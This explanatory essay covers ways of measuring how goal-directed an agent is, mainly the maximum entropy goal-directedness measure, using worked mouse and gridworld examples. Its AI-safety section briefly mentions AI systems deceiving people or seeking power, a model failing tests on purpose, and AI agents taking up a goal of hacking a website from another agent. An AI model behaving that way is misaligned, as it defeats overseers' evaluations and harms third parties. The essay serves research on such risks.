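# Measuring how goal-directed an agent is from its behaviour

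## What does it mean to measure goal-directedness?

An agent is goal-directed to the extent that pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long explained behaviour in terms of goals. In recent years, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to calculate how goal-directed an agent is from its behaviour.

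The usual small example is a mouse. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), it starts at the centre of a grid, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and moves left or right. If it gets the cheese once, that is weak evidence that it was pursuing the cheese, since a mouse moving at random would get it half the time. Ten successes in ten trials would be much stronger evidence, because a random mouse has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of that. Eight or more successes in ten would be less conclusive, because a random mouse has about a 1 in 18 chance of doing that well.

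More trials will show whether the mouse's record is due to luck, but not how goal-directed the mouse is. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time over thousands of trials is clearly not moving at random, but it also often goes the wrong way. Measuring how goal-directed it is requires some terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error.

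### Policies and utilities

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The 80% mouse's policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A policy describes only behaviour, so two mice with quite different brains can have the same one.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the observer takes the agent to prefer. MacDermott and colleagues assign +1 to the mouse getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is under the agent's policy. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. It is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for a mouse that always gets the cheese.

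The mouse's expected utility of 0.6 doesn't measure its goal-directedness, because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we score the cheese +2 and its absence −2, the same behaviour has an expected utility of 1.2. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions, then some utility function represents them. That function is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Researchers avoid the arbitrary units in one of two ways. Some divide one difference in expected utility by another, so that the units cancel. Others use utilities until the last step, then score predictions of the agent's moves instead.

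The mouse makes a single decision, but most agents of interest make many in a row. The standard model for a series of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward at each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The total reward serves as the utility. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze, where a designer can set a reward of −1 for every time step so that the shortest way out is the best one.

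A gridworld is an MDP laid out on squares. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one, in which the states are the squares, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Gridworlds are toys, but they are useful because a standard algorithm can work out the best move from every square. An experimenter can then measure exactly how far an agent departs from those moves.

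Three policies often serve as reference points. The uniform policy picks every available action with equal probability and is the usual baseline for chance. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected utility. When several actions tie for best, Arghal and colleagues assume that it chooses among them with equal probability. An epsilon-greedy policy takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and acts at random with probability ε.

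In the standard definition, an epsilon-greedy agent chooses at random with probability ε, and the random choice covers all the actions, including the best one. A mouse with two actions and ε = 0.4 therefore still goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) draws the random action only from the wrong ones, so ε is the actual error rate and the same mouse has ε = 0.2.

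### Entropy and the logarithmic score

Entropy measures how random a policy is. For a single choice with probabilities p(a), it is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

and for a whole policy one averages over the situations the agent meets. The 80% mouse has an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. The random mouse has ln 2, about 0.69, the most that two options allow. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms; one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, is about 0.69 nats.

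The logarithmic score grades a forecast by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that a mouse will go towards the cheese. The score is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it does and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it goes the other way. If the mouse really does go towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average score is −0.50. No other forecast does better on average, and this average is the negative of the entropy of the mouse's moves, as it always is when the forecast matches the true frequencies. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% averages −0.69. Assuming that the mouse is after the cheese, with some allowance for error, therefore raises the average score by 0.19 nats per move. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on this difference.

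This score penalises overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who says "99% towards the cheese" averages −0.93 against the 80% mouse, which is worse than knowing nothing. One who says "100%" scores minus infinity at the first wrong turn. So an observer cannot simply use the optimal policy as the forecast for a goal-directed agent, because a single mistake would refute it. The forecast has to allow for mistakes, and much of the technical work is deciding how many and what kind.

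The table compares four mice. Its last column shows the most that the cheese hypothesis can improve on a 50% forecast.

| Mouse | Moves towards the cheese | Expected utility | Entropy (nats) | Gain from assuming it seeks cheese (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mostly right | 80% | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always right | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

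The mouse that always turns left shows why entropy and the last column are kept separate. Its behaviour is perfectly regular, but you can predict it without knowing where the cheese is. Low entropy is therefore not evidence of a goal, since the moves have to depend on the cheese's location.

### Which goal, how directed, how able

Three mice could each find the cheese half the time for different reasons. One might have no interest in cheese and be wandering about. Another might be desperate for cheese but have lost its sense of smell. The third might be fully determined to reach a dark corner on the left, and sometimes find cheese on the way.

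One might want to know three things about an agent: which goal it has, how far its behaviour is directed at that goal, and how able it is to reach it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, addresses the first of these. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish their project from IRL because they want to know to what extent a system can be seen as pursuing a goal at all.

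Goal-directedness is hard to separate from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier work on AI, including MacDermott's, often equates goal-directedness with task performance, which arguably reveals more about capability. The paper instead defines goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal. Under this definition, an agent with poor abilities that does its best can be fully goal-directed and still fail.

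The complaint seems fair, although MacDermott and colleagues deliberately allow for agents with goals at every level of competence. Their score is still lower for the 80% mouse than for the mouse that never errs, and the mouse without a sense of smell would get zero however much it wanted the cheese. A zero of that kind is best read as a lack of evidence of a goal in the behaviour.

Ability also includes knowing the relevant facts. Levine's example is a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone has the right goal and may fly very well.

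### True reward, instructed goal, inferred utility

An observer also has to decide whether to compare the behaviour with the true reward, an instructed goal or an inferred utility. The true reward is the reward function defined for the environment or task; in a gridworld it is a few lines of code that anyone can read. An instructed goal is what somebody told the agent to do, as when Everitt and colleagues ask a language model to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. An inferred utility is a utility function that the observer chooses because it explains the behaviour.

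The goal an agent was given can differ from the goal that best predicts its behaviour. Levine warns that a program trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when it later runs in surroundings unlike those of its training. Instructions don't guarantee a match either. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square, and in one variant they left a key on the grid that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Those moves lower the model's score if goal-directedness is measured against the instruction. But an observer free to infer a utility from the model's behaviour could put a small value on keys, predict the same moves better, and so judge the model more goal-directed.

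Two measures can give different results for the same agent without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. Inferred utility requires the most caution, because an observer with enough freedom can find a utility function that fits almost any behaviour.

### The intentional stance

Most of these measures formalise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces the idea with a chess-playing computer. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move from its circuits and the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but neither works in practice against the best machines. The opponent can instead assume that the computer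 is trying to win, work out the most rational move, and expect it to make that move (the intentional stance). Dennett also gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict that it will go towards the cheese without studying how it was trained.

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the procedure into steps. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then works out what desires it ought to have. The predictor then expects it to act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires. In the formal measures, a utility function represents the desires, an imperfect policy such as the epsilon-greedy one represents the revised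 rationality, and the logarithmic score measures how good the prediction was.

The score also reflects Dennett's point that the intentional stance can partly succeed without predicting the exact move. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, so the stance may rule out most moves even when it can't identify the one that will be played. Suppose it narrows 30 legal moves to six, treats those six as equally likely, and the opponent's move is always among them. The forecast then scores ln 30 − ln 6, or about 1.6 nats, better than a uniform guess over all the legal moves.

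One objection to the intentional stance is that it applies too easily. Dennett raises this himself with the example of a lectern, which could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He answers that this description gives us no predictive power we did not already have. Subtracting the score of a random forecast also excludes the lectern, because it can do only one thing, so a uniform forecast is already perfect and the gain is zero. Dennett's own comparison is more demanding, since his alternatives to the intentional stance include physics and knowledge of the design, while random action is about the easiest alternative to beat. Orseau and colleagues come closer to his version by weighing descriptions of a system as an agent against descriptions of it as a mere input-output device.

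Dennett argues that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that a measure built on the stance can be objective. Some measures depend on the stance less than others. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow, and do not measure how well a goal predicts its behaviour.

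### Why AI safety researchers want a number

Many of the accidents and abuses that worry AI safety researchers involve a system that persistently pursues a goal. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unethical or unsafe means, such as deceiving people or acquiring resources and power, to reach a longer-term goal. Developers could use a measure of goal-directedness to track it during training. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using such a measure in tests for dangerous capabilities and in governance. The goals need not come from a person. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face after another AI agent supplied it.

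A model that does nothing harmful in a safety test may have no harmful aim, or may lack the skill to carry one out, so the test may not separate goal-directedness from ability. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with bad goals might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, because doing so serves those goals.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal with ones whose errors serve no goal. Hägele and colleagues put the same questions to a model many times, usually at least 30, and calculated what share of its error came from inconsistency between attempts. On multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests, that share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of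 a wrong goal. The models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which much stronger ones have since overtaken. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

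## How is goal-directedness measured against a known utility function?

A forecast of a goal-directed agent has to allow for mistakes, but a utility function alone does not specify how many mistakes to expect, or which ones. MacDermott and colleagues therefore derive a family of forecasts from one utility function, ranging from an agent that always does the best thing, through one that acts at random, to one that always does the worst. They pick the forecast that best fits the observed behaviour and measure how much better it predicts that behaviour than a random guess does. The result is called MEG, or known-utility MEG when the observer states the utility function in advance.

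### Building the forecasts

The observer begins with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. The mouse's model has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer treats the move as a decision and chooses a utility function that gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. This is a hypothesis about the mouse, and the rest of the calculation tests how well it predicts the mouse's moves.

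The next step is to find which expected utilities the mouse could attain. It can get the cheese with any probability from 0 to 1, so its expected utility can be anything from −1 to 1.

Many policies can attain the same expected utility. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on, has an expected utility of 0.6, and so does a mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second has 0.34. For each attainable expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy, so their forecast for 0.6 is the first policy.

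This rule comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. Under that principle, you choose the most random probability distribution that fits your assumptions, because it assumes the least beyond them. Here the only assumption is that the mouse pursues cheese with a certain degree of success. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proves that, for a forecaster who knows only averages, such as the mouse's average success, the maximum entropy forecast has the best worst-case logarithmic score. For example, the even-handed forecast averages −0.50 against either mouse. The lopsided forecast averages −0.34 against the lopsided mouse, but it scores minus infinity the first time the even-handed mouse misses cheese on the left.

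For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of success has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

In a soft-optimal policy, the probability of action *a* in situation *s* depends exponentially on its expected utility, scaled by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. A large positive β makes the best action almost certain, and a negative β favours the worse actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that expected reward always rises with β, so each level of success corresponds to exactly one β, which is the only number the observer has to adjust.

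Soft-optimal agents make a mistake less often the more utility it loses, whereas the epsilon-greedy agents that Orseau and colleagues use make all mistakes equally often. The two kinds of agent don't differ in the case of a mouse with only two moves, since it can make only one mistake.

### The formula, and the 80% mouse

Written out for a series of decisions, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right]$$

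Here π is the agent's actual policy and Π_U is the family of forecasts, one for each attainable expected utility. The term ln π′ is the logarithmic score of a forecast π′ on the action the agent took at step *t*, and the other logarithm is the score of a uniform guess among the |A_t| actions available at that step. The sum adds the differences between these two scores over all decisions. The average 𝔼_π is over the situations and actions that the agent brings about, so the result can change when the situations do. The maximum selects the forecast that predicts best.

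For the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, setting β = ln 2 in the soft-optimal policy formula gives the move towards the cheese a weight of e^(ln 2) = 2 and the move away a weight of e^(−ln 2) = ½. The forecast is 2 / 2.5 = 80% towards the cheese, which matches the mouse. The policy's expected utility is 0.6, though MacDermott and colleagues label the policy by its success rate, 0.8. MEG is the forecast's gain over a uniform guess, calculated earlier as −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

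If the mouse never fails, the forecast keeps improving as β grows. In the limit of infinite β, it predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, so MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

These numbers measure how much evidence each trial gives, on average, for the cheese forecast over random movement. The 80% mouse gives 0.19 nats per trial, so 24 trials give about 4.6 nats, or odds of roughly 100 to 1. The mouse that never fails gives as much evidence in seven trials.

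### Rescaling, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties that one would want from such a measure.

Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the measured goal-directedness. If an observer doubles every utility, or adds 5 to each, policies that tied on expected utility still tie. The most random policy in each tied group is therefore the same, and so is the whole family of forecasts. Doubling the utilities does halve the β of each forecast, so the forecast that had β = ln 2 now has β = ½ ln 2. Because β depends on the units of utility, it cannot itself serve as the measure of goal-directedness.

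MEG also cannot fall below zero, because the family always includes the uniform policy, which is the most random policy with its expected utility. It cannot exceed the sum of ln |A_t| over all decisions, because no forecast can score above 0. For a mouse that makes one choice between two moves, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, and for ten such choices it is 6.9. Scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable, because a longer task offers more opportunities to show a goal.

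An agent gets the maximum score if its policy is the only optimal one. Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and three of them lead to cheese. A mouse that always succeeds scores only ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29, out of a possible ln 4 = 1.39, because a random mouse would also succeed three times in four. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same effect in a small gridworld, where optimal agents scored lower when the goal covered more than one square.

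MEG is zero when nothing the agent does can affect the utility. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random of them is the uniform policy, and this is the only forecast in the family. For example, an agent that cannot affect tomorrow's weather has zero MEG for a utility function that depends only on that weather, however regular its behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard question this last result. If the grid contains no cheese, they argue, every strategy is optimal, and wandering about is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, they think whether the theorem applies depends on what exactly counts as affecting the utility. But the formula gives zero whenever all policies do equally well, as they do in both cases. Their better point is that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in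 such a grid, so it is no evidence that the mouse lacks the goal.

### Why not use inverse reinforcement learning directly?

The soft-optimal policy comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed. The observer chooses features of the agent's situation, such as its distance from the cheese or the number of steps it has taken. The method finds the most random policy that matches the agent's average on every feature. That policy has the soft-optimal form, with a weighted sum of the features in place of β times the utility. The method treats the weights as the agent's reward function.

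The maximum causal entropy method works well on imperfect behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues generated five noisy flights of a simulated helicopter that was meant to hover. An earlier method performed poorly because it looked for a cost function that would make the flights optimal, and none existed. The maximum causal entropy method allows for noise, so it could still learn a cost function from them. A controller optimized for that cost function produced flights at least as good as the original five.

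In IRL, the proportions of the weights express what the agent cares about, and their overall size expresses how reliably it acts on that, so an agent that often errs gets small weights. A utility function that an observer writes down has an arbitrary overall size. Putting the known utility function into the IRL formula in place of the weighted sum, to see how well it predicts, would therefore mean assuming an arbitrary level of competence.

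The table shows the average logarithmic score when an observer puts the mouse's utility into the formula with β fixed at 1. A uniform guess scores −0.69.

| Mouse | Utilities of +1 and −1 | Utilities of +2 and −2 | Best-fitting β, either scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets the cheese 80% of the time | −0.53 | −0.82 | −0.50 |
| Never fails | −0.13 | −0.018 | 0 |

Doubling the utilities raises the forecast success rate to 98%. The mouse that never fails then looks more goal-directed, although its behaviour is the same. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time looks less goal-directed, because the 98% forecast predicts its behaviour worse than a uniform guess does. MacDermott and colleagues print the scores of −0.13 and −0.018 close to a MEG of 0.19, but the scores are for the mouse that never fails and the MEG is for the 80% mouse.

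MEG avoids the problem by fitting β to the behaviour each time. It also works with utility functions of any form, whereas the original form of IRL finds only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people also use IRL with more complicated rewards, which seems to work in practice but loses the maximum entropy justification. MEG matches only expected utility, so it is in effect IRL with a single feature, the utility function, and β is that feature's weight.

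### Looking ahead: soft value iteration

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the value of a move depends on what the agent will do later. The agent also learns things along the way, such as where the wind has blown it, and a prediction of each move should use only what the agent knows by then. MEG therefore uses causal entropy, which adds up the randomness of the separate choices, each given the information available at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of the whole path instead favours actions with uncertain results, because that entropy also includes the randomness of the surroundings. In their example, an agent can take a safe path to its goal or a shortcut that may end badly, and a model that maximises whole-path entropy predicts that the agent will take the shortcut too often.

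The procedure for finding the right forecast in an MDP is soft value iteration. It starts from the last decision and works backwards with two equations:

$$Q(s,a)=U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right],\qquad V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Q is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, which is the utility earned at that step plus the expected value of the next state *s′*. V is the value of being in a state. In ordinary value iteration, V is the value of the best action. The soft version combines the values of all the actions and gives the best ones the most weight when β is large. The forecast gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ).

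Suppose the cheese is two moves away and the mouse gets it only if both moves are right. Set β = ln 2 again, and start with the second move:

- If the first move was right, the second is worth +1 or −1. The forecast is 80% for the right move, as before, and the soft value of this position is ln(2 + ½) / ln 2 = 1.32.
- If the first move was wrong, both second moves are worth −1. The forecast is 50% for each, and the soft value is ln(½ + ½) / ln 2 = 0.

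Soft values include a bonus for randomness. At this β, a free choice between two equal moves adds exactly 1, so a hopeless position has a value of 0 even though the mouse is certain to get −1. The same bonus raises the value of the good position above the +1 that the cheese is worth.

For the first move, the right choice is worth 1.32 and the wrong one 0, so the forecast gives them weights of 2.5 and 1. The right choice therefore has a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. Overall, this soft-optimal mouse gets the cheese 0.71 × 0.80 = 57% of the time and has an expected utility of 0.14.

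### Finding beta

The remaining task is to find the β that best predicts the agent. MacDermott and colleagues do this by trial and adjustment, in what they call Algorithm 1:

1. Start with any β.
2. Run soft value iteration to get the soft-optimal policy for that β.
3. Subtract the expected utility of this policy from that of the observed agent.
4. Multiply the difference by a small step size, add it to β, and go back to step 2 until β stops changing.
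5. Compute the average score of the final forecast and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

The procedure raises β, which sets the level of competence assumed in the forecast, when the observed agent does better than the forecast, and lowers it when the agent does worse. The difference in expected utility is exactly the slope of the predictive score with respect to β, so this moves β in the direction that improves the score. The score has only one peak, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a lower one.

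For the original mouse with one move and an 80% success rate, the calculation starts at β = 0, where the forecast is random and has an expected utility of 0. The mouse's expected utility is 0.6, so the gap is 0.6. With a step size of 1, the next β is therefore 0.6. A soft-optimal mouse with that β has an expected utility of 0.54, which leaves a gap of 0.06. The next two values of β are 0.66 and 0.68, and β converges to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For a mouse that never fails, β keeps increasing forever because no finite value predicts perfect success. This matters little in practice, since the score is within 0.003 nats of its limit by β = 3.

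*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses much the same fit to estimate how rational simulated people are, given a known reward. It finds the soft-optimal policy that diverges least from the person's actual policy, which is also the one with the best logarithmic score. The purpose there is to estimate β, while MEG uses β only to find the best forecast.

If a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time in the two-move task, the fitted β is 1.24 and MEG is 0.67 nats, more than three times the MEG for the same success rate with one move. A random mouse would get the cheese only a quarter of the time in the two-move task, so an 80% success rate is much harder to attribute to chance.

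### What the score leaves out

Gleave and Toyer show that in an MDP the average score of a soft-optimal forecast depends on the agent's behaviour only through its expected reward. Everything else in the expression depends on the environment and β. Two agents with the same expected utility in the same task therefore get the same known-utility MEG, whatever kinds of mistake they make. For example, the lopsided mouse, which never misses on the left and is mediocre on the right, scores 0.19, the same as the even-handed mouse. An observer might well want to know about this difference, because the lopsided mouse may have a bad right eye.

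It also follows that MEG ranks agents that do better than chance at one task in the same order as their expected utility. Everitt and colleagues complain that such measures equate goal-directedness with task performance, and for known-utility MEG in a fixed task, they are right about the ranking. But MEG also converts performance into a scale of evidence, which takes account of how easily an agent could have done as well by accident.

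### Agents that do the opposite

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. The best forecast of its behaviour has β = −∞ and predicts every move perfectly. A mouse that gets the cheese only 20% of the time scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident, and that someone who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false test must know the answers. They accept that one might prefer to call such an agent negatively goal-directed, and suggest giving MEG a minus sign whenever the agent's expected utility is lower than that of the uniform policy.

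| Gets the cheese | Expected utility | Best β | MEG (nats) | Signed MEG (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The signed version gives up a little of the invariance to rescaling. Multiplying all the utilities by a negative number, which turns seeking cheese into avoiding it, leaves the original measure unchanged but reverses the sign of the new one. This seems a minor loss, since a utility function with the reverse ranking describes a different goal. Everitt and colleagues include a sign in their measure from the start, and call a negative result "anti-goal-directedness".

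Always achieving the best outcome and always achieving the worst get the same score only when both outcomes are equally hard to achieve. In the two-move task, one sequence of moves gets the cheese and three miss it. A mouse that always succeeds scores ln 4 = 1.39, while one that always fails scores ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29. Consistent failure at a hard task is only weak evidence of goal-directedness, because random agents usually fail too.

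The measure's sign is useful for checking whether an AI system is pursuing the goal its developers chose, because without it, a system that reliably works against that goal could also score high. The unsigned measure is enough if the only question is whether the system's behaviour is organised around some outcome, either by pursuing it or by avoiding it.

### Access and computing cost

To compute MEG, an observer must be able to run other policies in the agent's environment or have a good simulator of it. This is easy to arrange for a program in a gridworld but hard for a wild mouse. Recordings of behaviour are enough to estimate how the agent acts and how well it does, but the calculation also needs the expected utility of soft-optimal agents, which may go to places the observed agent never visited. MacDermott and colleagues do not require a full causal model for this, so hidden common causes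 are not a concern.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. β is easy to find because it is a single number, but each adjustment requires another round of soft value iteration, which considers every action in every state. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, in a gridworld of 40 squares. The number of states grows very quickly in richer environments. A room with 100 light switches, for example, has about 10^30. Researchers can estimate the values from samples, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may still be intractable in complex settings, and they tested it only on small ones.

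Rajcic and Søgaard see a deeper difficulty when several agents influence one another. In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese and can watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Predicting either mouse then requires working out how it reasons about the other, and they argue that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

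This is less of a problem if the observer already knows how the other mouse behaves. Ziebart and colleagues studied three agents that chase and avoid one another on a four-by-four grid. They showed that if the policies of two agents are known, those policies become part of the third agent's environment, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. When none of the policies is known, Ziebart and colleagues estimate each in turn, using the current guesses about the others, and accept that the result may not be the best one.

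## What can be measured when the utility function is unknown?

Known-utility MEG tests a utility function that the observer specifies in advance, but often nobody has one to specify. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. The observer could instead search for the utility function that best explains the behaviour, but a search over all possible functions will always find one that fits.

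### The trivial fit

Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. The hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its moves, but a utility function that gives +1 for turning left and −1 for turning right predicts all of them. Under that function the mouse scores 0.69 nats, the same score that a mouse that always gets the cheese receives under a utility function that rewards getting it.

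The trick works for any deterministic policy, however long or strange. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy collects 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can do better over a fixed number of steps, so the policy is optimal. Saying that an agent maximises some utility function therefore gives no information about the agent.

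Policies that involve chance are just as easy to fit. If the utility of each action is the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it, U(s,a) = ln π(a|s), and β is 1, the soft-optimal formula gives the agent's own policy. No forecast can do better, so the score is the entropy of a uniform guess minus the entropy of the agent's behaviour. MEG then measures only how regular the behaviour is.

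### The debate over coherence arguments

AI safety researchers know this problem from a dispute about coherence arguments, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose out. In Levine's version, an agent with circular preferences will pay for each trade around the circle and end up poorer. On this reasoning, capable agents should behave like expected utility maximisers, and some people concluded that advanced AI will pursue goals.

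In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, even behaviour nobody would call goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the objection with a creature that twitches on the ground, and may want to make exactly those twitches at exactly those moments. Paying to end up back where it started doesn't show that an agent lacks a utility function either. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up in the same place with less money, but they may have wanted to visit Paris.

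Grace then makes two arguments against Shah. The first is that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while what matters is probability. Pressure towards coherence could make goal-directed behaviour much more likely without ruling out the twitching creature. The second is that behaviour an observer can describe as coherent may be incoherent given the agent's actual preferences. Suppose a software assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer can find a utility function that fits these choices, such as one that values saying yes. But if the assistant really prefers money and good memberships, and weighs them inconsistently, it or its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency, and its behaviour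 will change.

This seems right as an argument about which AI systems we should expect, though Grace admits to not knowing how strong the pressure is. It is less useful for measuring goal-directedness from behaviour, because it relies on preferences inside the agent. Grace gives the example of two parked cars that look the same from outside, though the couple in one is happy to sit there and the couple in the other can't agree on where to go.

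Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, help the observer by restricting what the utility function may be about. Their agent acts in a world without chance and cares only about which state it ends in. For example, an agent might always stay where it is in a world of three rooms, each reachable from the others at every step. In room A it passes up room B, so A must be worth at least as much as B. It also passes up A when it is in B, so B must be worth at least as much as A. The same reasoning applies to room C, so all three rooms must be worth the same. The behaviour therefore fits only a utility function that gives the agent no reason to do one thing rather than another.

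This result depends entirely on the restriction. If the agent can also earn rewards along the way, a reward for each decision to stay put fits its behaviour perfectly. Wentworth makes the more general point in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), an online discussion, that any system is optimal for objectives made up to suit it, but not every system is optimal with respect to money, energy or other things people care about. In the same discussion, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees on a different point, arguing that the coherence theorems assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes and do not prove that a capable agent must. MEG makes the same assumption, because a utility function ranks all outcomes.

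### Taking the maximum over a class

MacDermott and colleagues also restrict the utility function. They define unknown-utility MEG as the highest known-utility MEG that any function in a chosen class 𝒰 achieves:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{U\in\mathcal U}\ \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

The observer can specify the class of utility functions directly, or can name target variables that the agent might care about and allow every utility function over them. Leaving the agent's own actions out of the targets excludes the function that rewards whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

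The natural target for the mouse is whether it gets the cheese. Infinitely many utility functions are possible over those two outcomes, but rescaling doesn't affect MEG, so only three cases matter: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. If the mouse succeeds 80% of the time, either preference gives 0.19 nats, with β positive for preferring cheese and negative for preferring no cheese, and indifference gives 0. Its unknown-utility MEG is therefore 0.19 nats, the same as before.

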